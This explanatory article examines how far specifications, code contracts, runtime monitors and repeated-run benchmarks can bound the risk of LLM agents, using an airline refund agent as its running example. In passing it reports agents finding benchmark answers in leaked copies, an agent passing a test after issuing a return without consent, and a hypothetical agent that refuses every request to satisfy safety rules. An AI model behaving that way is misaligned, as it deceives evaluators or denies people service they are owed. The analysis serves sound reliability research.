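# Bounded-risk reliability for language-model agents: what specification and testing can guarantee

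## Agents, contracts and failures

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model choose and carry out actions through tools. A language model on its own only returns text, but an agent passes some of that text to other software as instructions, so a reply can move money, change a record or send an email. Companies use agents to write code, search documents and answer customers. An agent can handle the same request well one time and badly the next, so anyone who deploys one needs to know how often it will fail and how much harm a failure can do. Software engineers approach such questions about ordinary programs by writing a specification, an exact statement of acceptable behavior, and then proving or testing that the program meets it. How far these methods apply to agents is unsettled.

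The example here is an airline whose agent cancels bookings and pays refunds, handling 10,000 requests a day. The airline and all its figures are illustrative, but the setting is close to one that researchers use. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and gives agents thirteen tools and a written policy to follow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends this test bed for reliability work, partly because errors can accumulate over long dialogues and partly because customer service exposes failures such as policy violations and unfinished transactions.

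### The agent loop

An agent works in rounds. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write one round as S → Y → A → O → S′. The state S is everything available to the program: the customer's goal, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, the list of tools and the condition of the outside systems. The program turns part of that state into a prompt, and the model returns an output Y. Ordinary code parses Y into an action A, usually a tool call, which performs one action in the outside system. The tool runs and returns a result O, which the program adds to its state to form S′. The next round then begins.

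Suppose a customer writes to the airline asking to cancel a trip and get the money back. The agent might leave this trace, the ordered record of its tool calls, their arguments and their results:

| Round | Tool call and arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | find_customer(email address) | Customer 5512, identity confirmed |
| 2 | get_booking(K7P2) | Belongs to 5512; $420 paid by card; flexible fare; active |
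| 3 | get_fare_rules(flexible) | Cancellation allowed; fee $60 |
| 4 | ask_customer("Cancel K7P2 for a refund of $360?") | "Yes" |
| 5 | cancel_booking(K7P2) | Status: cancelled |
| 6 | pay_refund(K7P2, $360, original card) | Refund accepted |

In round 6, the prompt contained the price and the fee, and the model produced their difference, $360. Nothing in the loop described so far compares that figure with the booking record.

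### Why the same request can end differently

Sampling is the most direct source of variation. A model builds its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and code called the decoder picks a token. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example in which the next token names a support agent's next action. Scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 give probabilities of 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking a question and 0.019 for denying the request. If every request produced these scores, an agent whose decoder samples from the probabilities would deny about one request in fifty, or 190 a day at the airline's volume. Temperature, a setting that divides the scores before the softmax, changes the probabilities. The probability of denial falls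 to 0.001 at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 0.079 at a temperature of 2. One different token can change the rest of the trace, because the program acts on it and later rounds build on the result.

At temperature zero, the decoder normally picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling, but replies can still differ. Computers round their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server that processes many users' requests in one batch may change the order when the batch size changes. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the small difference can change which one the decoder picks. Willison (2025) relays the argument of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that varying server load is the main reason for the differences users see. According to *The Unseen Variable*, a secondhand account, the company requested 1,000 completions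 of one prompt at temperature zero and got 80 distinct ones, but all 1,000 were identical when it used numerical routines whose results don't depend on batch size.

Outputs can also diverge without batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines requests that run strictly one at a time and traces divergence to the server's reuse of cached computation. It also cites a comparison in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites repeated temperature-zero runs of one test suite in which accuracy moved by double-digit percentages. When the temperature is above zero, numerical noise and sampling act together. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that the effect is negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model is undecided. The toy agent's choice between looking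 up the order and escalating it falls in that range.

Operators can remove most of this variation, but doing so slows the system down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, a program for serving models, against 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version. *Same Request, Different Answer* points out that SGLang's benchmarks ran with the cache off, so the slowdown in a cached service is unknown. In a test that *LLM-42* (2026) describes, a single request that needed determinism cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. Determinism would also be of limited help to the airline, because an agent that computes the wrong refund from a given conversation would compute it every time, and a customer who phrases the request differently would still start a different computation.

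The other sources lie outside the model. The context can change. For example, a search for the fare rules may return last year's page, which lists no fee, and the model then calculates a refund of $420. Tool results can change too. If the payment in round 6 goes through but the confirmation is lost and the tool returns a time-out, the agent may well call pay_refund again, and the customer receives $720 in total.

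Yao and colleagues ran each task repeatedly with the same instructions and database, so only the wording of the simulated customer and the agent varied. In their retail domain, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024 that has long since been overtaken, solved about 61% of tasks on a single try but only about 25% on all eight tries. If every try at every task had had an independent 61% chance of success, the agent would have solved only about 2% of tasks all eight times. The gap between 25% and 2% implies that the agent was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, a difference that the average success rate does not show.

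Two runs can differ without either failing, as when they word an apology differently but pay the same refund. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen ways a language-model system can fail. Several would be visible in the airline's trace, including a call to a tool that does not exist, a tool that breaks down after a valid call, and the loss of earlier conversation from the context. In another, the output is well formed but breaks a business rule. This raises no error, so a refund of $420 in round 6 would look exactly like a success.

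### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

The $420 refund counts as a failure only if someone has already written down what the right refund is. The standard notation for this dates from Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which proposed stating what a program does as a relation between two assertions. In its usual modern form, {P} C {Q} means that if the precondition P is true before the command C starts, the postcondition Q will be true when C finishes.

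For an ordinary function, Q follows from the text of the code. Suppose the airline computes refunds with the single instruction

due := paid − fee

and wants the postcondition Q that due lies between zero and the price paid. Hoare's rule for assignments says to take Q and replace "due" by the expression that the instruction assigns to it. The result is 0 ≤ paid − fee ≤ paid. That holds exactly when the fee is neither negative nor larger than the price, so this is the precondition P. The argument is complete, and it covers every booking the airline will ever sell. Nobody had to run the code.

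An invariant is a condition that stays true throughout a program's run. Under Hoare's rule for loops, if each pass through a loop preserves a condition, any number of passes preserves it. An agent is a loop, so the rule applies to it. For example, if no single round can push the total refunded on a booking above the price paid, no sequence of rounds can. It is hard to prove that no single round can do this, because each round includes a model call.

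Bertrand Meyer turned these assertions into a working method called design by contract. In Artima's *Design by Contract*, he compares two routines in a program to a client and a supplier in business who agree on a precise statement of mutual obligations and benefits. The calling routine must satisfy the precondition, and the routine it calls must then satisfy the postcondition. In *Applying “Design by Contract”*, Meyer presents the method as a way to achieve reliability, which he defines as correctness together with robustness.

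A contract, then, is a specification split into what must hold before a step, during it and after it. For the tool pay_refund(booking, amount, method) the airline might write three:

| Contract | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | The booking belongs to the identified customer, its status is cancelled, and the fare rules allow a refund | The booking stays cancelled | The payment record names this booking and the original payment method |
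| Amount | The amount equals the price paid less the fee, and exceeds zero | Total refunds on the booking never exceed the price paid | Total refunds have risen by exactly the amount |
| Single payment | No refund on this booking exists or is pending | At most one payment request is open | One refund exists, or none exists and the tool has returned an error |

The tool is ordinary code, and engineers can check or prove that it satisfies the postconditions in the last column when the preconditions in the first column hold. But the model picks the arguments, so it is the client responsible for meeting those preconditions. Hoare's rule for sequences lets a proof continue from one step to the next only if the first step establishes what the second one needs. Here the first step is a model call, which has not been proven to establish the tool's preconditions, so the proof cannot continue to the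 tool call.

### What a contract can do around a model call

In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the command as C = M(π(x)), where the program puts its state x into a prompt template π and the model M answers. They argue that Q "never holds by construction" for such a command; it holds only where the surrounding program checks it. In principle, a model is a program too, and with sampling off its output follows from its weights, but nobody has a practical way to deduce a fact about fares and fees from billions of learned numbers. The airline's code can count only on getting back some string of tokens. Forbidding overpayment in the prompt makes it less likely but does not prove that it can't happen.

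Weng and colleagues grade constraints by how firmly the program enforces them. A prompt-only constraint is a request to the model. A code-checked constraint is enforced by a program that tests the model's output and rejects or repairs a bad value, so only a bug in the check can defeat it. A capability-bound constraint leaves the model no means of breaking it. The airline could make the refund amount capability-bound by removing it as an argument. The call pay_refund(booking) would then compute $360 with the one-line function above, and the model could no longer propose any figure. Real interfaces mix these grades. In the simulated airline of Yao and colleagues, the software rejects a payment method missing from the customer's profile, but the baggage allowance exists only as text in the policy.

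A check also lets the airline prove that either the refund is right or no refund goes out. This guarantee is weaker than "the refund is right", but it holds for every possible model output, provided that the check is correct and the records it reads are accurate.

In *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, Leoveanu-Condrei (2025) builds such checks into a software layer around single model calls. The layer first checks the input's data type, then tests the preconditions, lets the model generate an output, and tests the postconditions. When a test fails, the layer can retry up to a set number of times, adding the new error message and earlier ones to the prompt so that the model does not repeat those errors. It treats each call as a random trial that either satisfies the contract or does not, and tracks the share of successes, P_succ, over a sliding window of recent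 calls. Two agents that satisfy the same contracts count as equivalent with respect to them, though they may differ in cost and P_succ.

The paper openly presents the design as probabilistic, but it reports no experiments and leaves formal proofs about the layer to future work. P_succ is a record of recent calls and does not put an upper limit on failures among future ones. The layer also runs a fallback routine whether or not the contract held, so that a failed contract never stops the system. Leoveanu-Condrei describes the result as a drop from verified to best-effort behavior. That may be fine for a document summary, but for the refund tool, the programmer would have to write a fallback that pays nothing and hands the case to a person.

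### Safety and liveness

An agent can avoid every forbidden payment by paying nothing, so computer scientists distinguish safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property requires that nothing forbidden happens, for example that the agent never refunds more than the customer paid. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as every customer entitled to a refund getting one. A single overpayment in a trace refutes the safety property, but no finite trace can refute the liveness property unless the airline adds a deadline, because the refund might still come.

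An agent that refuses every request satisfies the safety property. Hoare noted the same gap in his triples, which describe a program's result only if the program finishes, so an agent that loops forever violates none of them. A trace conforms if it breaks no written specification, so conformance does not imply that the agent completed the task. An agent can also complete the task without conforming. Yao and colleagues score an agent by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking that the agent's messages contain the required information, and they concede that an agent could pass after issuing a return without the customer's consent.

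Checks in code suit safety properties because code can block a call, though it cannot make a model produce the right one. The airline therefore needs to know whether anyone can justify a bounded-risk claim about its agent, meaning a stated upper limit on the probability or loss of a named failure, with the confidence in that limit and the conditions under which it holds. Contracts may deliver such bounds, since code can enforce a condition whatever the model returns. But this requires the right conditions, which builders of real systems often fail to write, and tools that report the true state of the world. A more skeptical view is that contracts only lower failure rates, so the airline pays fewer wrong refunds than it did last month but has no defensible figure for how many remain. It is also possible that the airline cannot bound the probability of failure but can still limit the loss by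 capping what the agent pays out in a day.

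## How a bound on risk differs from a lower failure rate

Suppose the airline updates its agent and measures a drop in failures from 4% of requests to 1%. At 10,000 requests a day, that is 300 fewer failures, and the improvement may well be real. A bounded-risk claim is harder to make because it commits the airline to a numerical limit on risk for requests it has not yet seen. There is also no agreed way to write such a claim. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper* that the AI industry has neither a good definition of agent reliability nor good tools for measuring it.

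### The parts of a bounded-risk claim

A bounded-risk claim has six parts. The table shows them for one claim the airline might make. All the airline's figures are illustrative.

| Part | Question it answers | The airline's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Failure event | What counts as a failure? | The agent pays a refund larger than the price paid less the fee |
| Unit of exposure | Per what? | One customer request |
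| Operating distribution | Under which mix of requests, users, tool states and faults? | The mix of the past three months, including the usual tool errors |
| Limit | How high could the probability be? | At most 0.1%, or ten overpayments a day on average |
| Confidence | How dependable is the method that produced the limit? | 95% |
| Voiding conditions | When does the claim lapse? | Any change to the model, prompt, tools or fare rules, or a marked change in the mix of requests |

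The 95% confidence level describes the method used to calculate the limit. If the airline repeated its whole test many times and calculated a limit each time, at least 95% of those limits would be at or above the true probability of failure. The airline would need to run more trials to establish a lower limit with the same confidence.

Reliability engineers have long defined a system's reliability as its chance of doing its job for a stated length of time, in stated conditions of use, without failing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser and colleagues, Princeton University) doubts that this definition can yet be applied to agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, which makes "failure" ambiguous. It may meet web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed mix of demands over which to calculate a failure rate. The software,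 data and users around it also keep changing.

These doubts are less serious for the airline than for the maker of a general-purpose assistant. Ordinary code can compute the refund due, so an overpayment can be defined exactly. The operating distribution is the weaker part of the claim because customers can write anything they like.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, accept a reliability claim only if it comes with a failure definition, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They recommend recording all three before giving a system more autonomy. In their view, the evidence holds only while the operating conditions stay materially the same, so an airline that edits its agent's prompt has to retest whatever the edit affects.

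The claim that failures fell from 4% to 1% leaves most of the table blank. For example, it doesn't specify the type of failure. The 400 daily failures before the update might have been 390 unfinished requests and 10 overpayments, and the 100 afterwards might be 60 unfinished requests and 40 overpayments. Total failures would then have fallen by three quarters while overpayments, the expensive kind, quadrupled. The requests may also have become easier, perhaps because the holiday season ended that week. And the airline may have run too few trials, since one failure in 100 independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure probability as high as 4.7%.

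Neither kind of claim implies the other. The airline could show that at most 5% of requests fail even if it hasn't improved the agent. It could also cut failures sharply and still be unable to rule out a worse month. A comparison is enough for choosing between two versions of the agent, as long as both faced the same tasks. To decide whether either version should pay refunds unsupervised, the airline needs a limit on how often that version fails.

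### How exposure changes a small probability

Even at a failure probability of 0.01% per task, the expected number of failures over a million tasks is 100. The airline handles a million requests in 100 days, so it should expect about one failure a day.

This expected number doesn't depend on whether the failures are independent, but their timing does. If they are independent, about 37% of days pass without a failure. If they share a cause, such as a corrupted fare table, the airline might have no failures for three months and then 100 in one afternoon.

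The strictness of a limit depends on its unit as well as its number. A limit of 0.01% per tool call is weaker than the same limit per request, because one refund takes six calls. The per-call limit would allow up to about six failed requests a day. Aviation regulators set their target for catastrophic failures at one per billion flight hours. Agents have no established unit, but Pan and colleagues suggest task-hours or tool calls.

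Longer tasks have more chances to fail. Suppose an agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time, its steps fail independently, and one failed step ruins the task. It would complete a 50-step task with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Even a six-step refund would fail about 6% of the time, or roughly 590 requests a day at the airline. To complete 99% of 50-step tasks, the agent would need to succeed at about 99.98% of its steps. Real steps are seldom independent, because an agent can recover from an error or carry it forward. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence of independence.

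Comparing failure counts without accounting for exposure can be misleading. Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report disengagements, the occasions on which a car leaves autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo had 0.083 disengagements per thousand miles and Zoox had 0.593, about seven times as many. Waymo still reported more disengagements in total, 224 against Zoox's 58, because it drove much further.

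Even the weaker claim that failures are falling needs the same care. In the same data, Cruise's disengagement rate fell by about 7% a month and Waymo's by about 2%. Waymo's decline appears weakly significant under a standard model of random counts, but the monthly counts vary more than that model assumes. When Pan and colleagues allow for the extra variation, they cannot distinguish Waymo's trend from no change. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of failure, because they miss dangerous driving in which nobody took over. The researchers could do this analysis only because California's records include mileage. They know of no comparable public record for agents in use.

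### Equal failure rates with unequal losses

Suppose two versions of the airline's agent each mishandle 1% of requests, or 100 a day, and each costs the airline $6,000 a day in overpayments. Version A omits the cancellation fee and overpays by $60 every time. Version B overpays by $10 in 99 cases, but in the hundredth it refunds a whole group when one passenger cancels, overpaying by $5,010.

The usual way to combine probability with severity is to multiply them:

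risk = P(failure) × average loss when a failure occurs

For both versions this gives 0.01 × $60 = $0.60 per request. The formula distinguishes between agents with the same failure rate, such as two file-management agents that Rabanser and colleagues describe. Both complete 80% of their tasks, but one occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder and the other permanently deletes shared documents. The formula doesn't distinguish version A from version B, even though B's worst single loss is over 80 times larger.

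Pan and colleagues use the same formula and note that agents often have heavy-tailed losses, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A short test may include none of the catastrophic cases, so its average is a poor guide. A bounded-risk claim about money must therefore state which loss it limits, such as the average per request, the total on a bad day or the largest single payment. A cap in code could limit the last of these.

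### Persistent and erratic failures

Two agents can also fail equally often but on different tasks. One always fails on the same 1% of tasks, while the other has a 1% chance of failing on every task. Researchers distinguish such agents by running each task several times and reporting two measures. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. For a single task on which each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

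pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark averages these values over its tasks. For the two agents above, eight attempts per task would give:

| Measure | Always fails on the same 1% of tasks | Fails at random 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one attempt | 99% | 99% |
| pass@8 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| pass^8 | 99% | 92.3% |

The right measure depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer who can test ten versions of a program and keep one that works cares about pass@10. An airline whose agent issues refunds can't pay ten and keep only the correct one, so pass@k would overstate the agent's reliability.

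In practice p is unknown, and researchers estimate both measures from n runs of a task, of which c succeed. *Think Before You Act* (2026) gives the usual estimators, in which C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose an agent completes a task in six of eight runs. The eight runs form 28 possible pairs. Both runs succeed in 15 of the pairs and both fail in one, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%.

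An agent may fail a task on only some attempts or on every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports both patterns for the model GLM-5.3-Flash, which made three attempts at each of a set of multi-stage analytical tasks. In one category of 48 tasks, the model was right every time on 31.2% and at least once on 54.2%, so its result varied on 23% of them. In another category, it failed every attempt at all 18 tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that scores typically fall by a factor of two to three from pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) to pass^3 (success on all three).

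*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests newer models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but its estimated pass^20 was only 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth in average success (58.31%) but second in pass^20 (46.89%). As with GPT-4o on *τ-bench*, Astra's average combines tasks it almost always completes with tasks on which it is much weaker.

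Persistent failures are easier to guard against than random ones, but they depend more on the operating distribution. If the airline's agent fails only on group bookings, a single rule can send those to a person, whereas random failures would require a check on every payment. But if group bookings rise from 1% of requests to 3% before a holiday, an agent that always fails on them goes from 100 failures a day to 300, while one that fails at random stays at 100. A bound for the persistent agent therefore has to include the share of group bookings under which it holds.

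Repeated runs can also mislead when they share hidden conditions. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that pass^k equals the k-th power of the single-attempt success rate only if the runs are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) analyzes the case where all k runs share a condition, such as a prompt template or cached data. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on average. If three runs are independent, the chance that all succeed (pass^3) is 72.9%, and the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@3) is 99.9%. If a shared condition instead makes all three succeed together 90% of the time and fail together the other 10%, both measures are 90%. A large gap between the observed values and those expected under independence is a reason to look for a shared cause before treating the runs as separate evidence.

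Neither measure is an upper limit on failure. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calls pass^k a pessimistic bound on a model's capabilities, since an agent can't succeed on all k attempts more often than on a single attempt. But a reported pass^k is still an estimate from particular tasks, and it doesn't include a confidence level on its own. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an agent with no successes gets an estimated pass@k of zero even though its true chance of success may be above zero. Similarly, an agent that never fails in testing gets an estimated pass^k of 100% but may still fail in use.

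### Measuring reliability across 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues have made one of the broadest attempts to measure how agents fail as well as how often. Drawing on safety practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, they divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take actions in the same order, and consume similar resources |
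| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changes in data formats and tool interfaces, and rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a combined measure called the Brier score |
| Safety | The share of tasks without a rule violation, and the severity of violations when they occur |

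They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. The second was the simulated airline of *τ-bench*. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier research had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

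Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. To test robustness, the researchers reworded each task in five ways, made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as field names and date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the traces and judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious its errors were.

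The score for consistent outcomes differs from a success rate because it measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its score on that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, while an agent that completes 71.1% scores 0.71.

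The main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on *τ-bench* and barely visible on GAIA, perhaps because *τ-bench* offers fewer ways to go wrong. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. They coped well with tool faults and format changes, but several lost accuracy when the same request was worded differently. Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

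Safety improved more clearly, with recent frontier models breaking markedly fewer rules on *τ-bench* and rarely committing serious violations. The most common violation in every model was a wrong amount, such as an incorrect charge or refund, which is the failure the airline most needs to limit.

These results still don't establish a bound on risk. The highest compliance score on the dashboard is 0.99, averaged over both benchmarks, so about one task in 100 involved a violation. The same rate at the airline would produce 100 violations a day, but a score from simulated tasks can't establish what the airline's rate would be. Attempting 26 tasks five times each also gives only 130 runs, too few to learn much about rare violations. Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics as a first step that makes agents comparable today, while the formal definitions needed for a classical reliability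 claim are still missing.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the most important violations are rare, and an average would hide them. They calculate the safety score as

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

and give severity a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Consider an agent that behaves safely on 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe on the remaining 1%. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. In an equal average of four dimensions, those catastrophes would lower its overall score by only 0.0025. The researchers therefore report safety separately and treat any deterioration in it as a breach of a hard limit.

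This solves only part of the problem, because a score of 0.99 still looks excellent on its own. The severity scale also stops at 1, so a violation that costs $5,000 and one that costs $5 million can receive the same weight. The airline would need to know the number of serious violations and the size of each loss, but the score combines them into one figure.

### Limits of the study and newer models

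Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the program that connects the model to its tools, and another scaffold could change the results. The safety scores depend on a language model's judgment, which can be unreliable. Running models at temperature zero may make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that maximize accuracy. The study also excludes deliberate attacks, so its scores wouldn't support a claim about customers who try to trick the airline's agent.

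A faulty formula in the preprint gave an outcome-consistency score of zero to every task on which an agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Agents could also find GAIA's answers, for example in online copies of the benchmark. The final version corrects the formula and blocks the leaks that the researchers found.

The final version also added recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their accuracy rose noticeably, but on GAIA both were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a reliability score of 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other, so a model's score depends heavily on the tasks. On November 25, 2026, the dashboard still listed 15 agents, none newer than those in the final paper. Princeton had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were also absent, so the finding of small gains doesn't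 cover the latest models. The 20-attempt results show that Opus 5 and Astra are still inconsistent, but they don't measure the other three dimensions.

### Whether better models make reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measurement even as models become more capable. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can be fully confident every time without being wrong, but current models are far from perfect accuracy. Two equally accurate agents can fail in different ways. If one fails on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks, its operator can correct those failures or route the tasks elsewhere, which is much harder when the failures change from run to run. They add that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks, so accuracy will probably stay below 100%.

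That last argument is less convincing for the airline, because its refund rules don't get harder each time a better model comes out. An agent could become almost perfectly accurate at this one job, and the practical differences between reliable and unreliable agents would then shrink. But the airline would still have to show how accurate the agent was. At 10,000 requests a day, an accuracy of 99.99% leaves about one failure a day, and you can't tell from the accuracy figure whether that failure costs $60 or $5,010.

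## Whether the written specification covers what matters

A proof that an agent never breaks its specification is only as useful as the specification. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe FORGE, a run-time monitor, meaning ordinary code that checks each proposed tool call and blocks those that break a specification. They explicitly assume that the written policy faithfully represents what its user intended. FORGE will therefore allow any unsafe action that the policy permits, and it cannot supply a necessary condition that the policy lacks.

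The premise also limits what a bounded-risk claim can rest on. Let H be a failure that the airline cares about, and let V be the event that a trace breaks the written specification. Then

P(H) ≤ P(V) + P(H and not V)

A monitor that never misses a violation makes P(V) zero. The other term is the probability that a trace conforms to the specification but still causes harm, and a proof of conformance does not limit that probability. If one request in 1,000 produced such a trace, the airline would have ten harmful outcomes a day even though every trace conformed.

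P(H and not V) is above zero when the relevant rule is missing or wrong, or when no program can decide whether a trace satisfies it. P(V) stays above zero if the airline checks a rule on only some of the paths that lead to a payment. The table gives an invented airline example of each gap.

| Gap | What happens | Why no check stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule never written | A customer asks how much she would get back if she cancelled. The agent cancels her trip and refunds $360. | The amount is right, and no rule requires her to have asked for a cancellation. |
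| Rule written wrongly | A customer flies out, cancels the return flight and gets a refund for both. | The policy bars refunds once any flight in the booking has departed, but the code looks only at the last flight. |
| Rule no program can decide | The agent calls the $60 fee a "government charge", so the customer doesn't dispute it. | The payment is correct, and code cannot judge whether an explanation misleads. |
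| Rule checked on some paths | A customer gets one refund through the chat and another through a tool for mass cancellations during storms. | Only the chat looks for earlier refunds. |

### Rules that nobody wrote

In the refund trace at the start, the agent asked the customer to confirm the cancellation, but none of the airline's three contracts for pay_refund required it to. Running the checks wouldn't reveal the omission, because a missing rule raises no error. Software that infers specifications from existing code wouldn't reveal it either because, as Weng and colleagues point out, such software can recover what the code does but not what it should do.

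Researchers who test agents often leave the rules unwritten too. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. They found that 61% gave the agent no rules, and another 24% gave only goals with undefined terms, such as an instruction to refuse anything "unsafe". Only 9% stated rules that someone could check against a trace. In one benchmark for customer-records software, the agent was supposed to refuse a question about a sales lead on privacy grounds in one task but answer an almost identical question in another, so no single rule could fit both. Benchmarks are only a proxy for practice, though, and a company may write better rules for its own agent.

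The airline's task is easier than most. All five benchmarks with checkable rules for the agent as a whole concerned agents with a narrow job and a limited set of tools, so engineers could ask what might go wrong with each tool. That can still produce a long list. Hong and colleagues needed a policy for an agent that handles medical records, and a language model wrote them 50 rules. They then ran an automated hazard analysis, which works back from possible harms to requirements, and it produced 5,138 candidate requirements. From a small sample of these they distilled 43 more rules, only five of which were duplicates. They later set aside 31 of the combined 88 rules as out of scope, but the exercise suggests that the original 50 were incomplete.

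### Errors in turning a policy into code

A company's policy usually starts as prose, and someone has to turn it into rules that a program can apply. Language models now do some of this work. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a model may omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support, or misstate a condition. They therefore check coverage (each requirement has at least one formal rule representing it) and faithfulness (each formal rule has a basis in the text). The airline's faulty rule about departed flights would pass a coverage check, because a rule on the subject exists. A faithfulness check might catch it, if the checker noticed that "any flight" had become "the last flight".

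Neither check is a proof, because one side of the comparison is written in ordinary language. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which describes another system for translating policies into rules, adds that ambiguous or context-dependent wording can yield incomplete or incorrect rules. It also warns that models can generate plausible but wrong rules.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) divides the checking of a specification between a program and a language model. One model writes rules in Cedar, an access-policy language released by Amazon Web Services. A program then checks the syntax, confirms that the rules refer to real tools and fields, and looks for rules that contradict each other or have no effect. A second model assesses whether the rules match the meaning of the original policy, and the first model revises them using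 both sets of comments. The paper describes the resulting policies as formally verified. That description is fair for their syntax and internal consistency, but the evidence that they match the original policy is a language model's assessment.

The researchers tried the pipeline on the 88 medical rules, 23 of which Hong and colleagues had coded by hand. They replayed 300 recorded runs of ordinary tasks in which the hand-coded checks had prevented every violation of those 23 rules. The generated rules still blocked more than half the runs, which Mondl and colleagues attribute to wider coverage. But the generated rules also blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

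That may have been correct, since the two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any change. But the rules may also be too strict to use. The experiment can't show whether they are, because it measured coverage and not whether the agent could still do its work. An agent in a recording can't respond to a denial by asking for the missing confirmation. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers switch off rules that are too strict, as the airline's staff would be tempted to do if its rules blocked nearly every refund.

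### Rules that code cannot decide

Some rules have to stay in prose. Hong and colleagues examined the policies of three agents and asked which requirements ordinary code could enforce. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), including 42 of the 51 for the airline agent of *τ²-Bench*, a successor to *τ-bench*. Nearly all of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as comparing a tool's arguments with the database.

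The remaining requirements concerned the agent's tone, forbade invented information, prescribed an order for the conversation, or depended on common sense. For example, the airline policy forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code can't reliably decide whether "this delay ruined my holiday" is an explicit request. It is even harder to decide whether a refund explanation is misleading, because it can give the customer the wrong idea even when every sentence in it is true.

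Engineers can replace such a rule with one that code can check. Hong and colleagues give the example of blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is easy to enforce but slightly wrong, because a customer who writes "please pay me for the delay" would get nothing.

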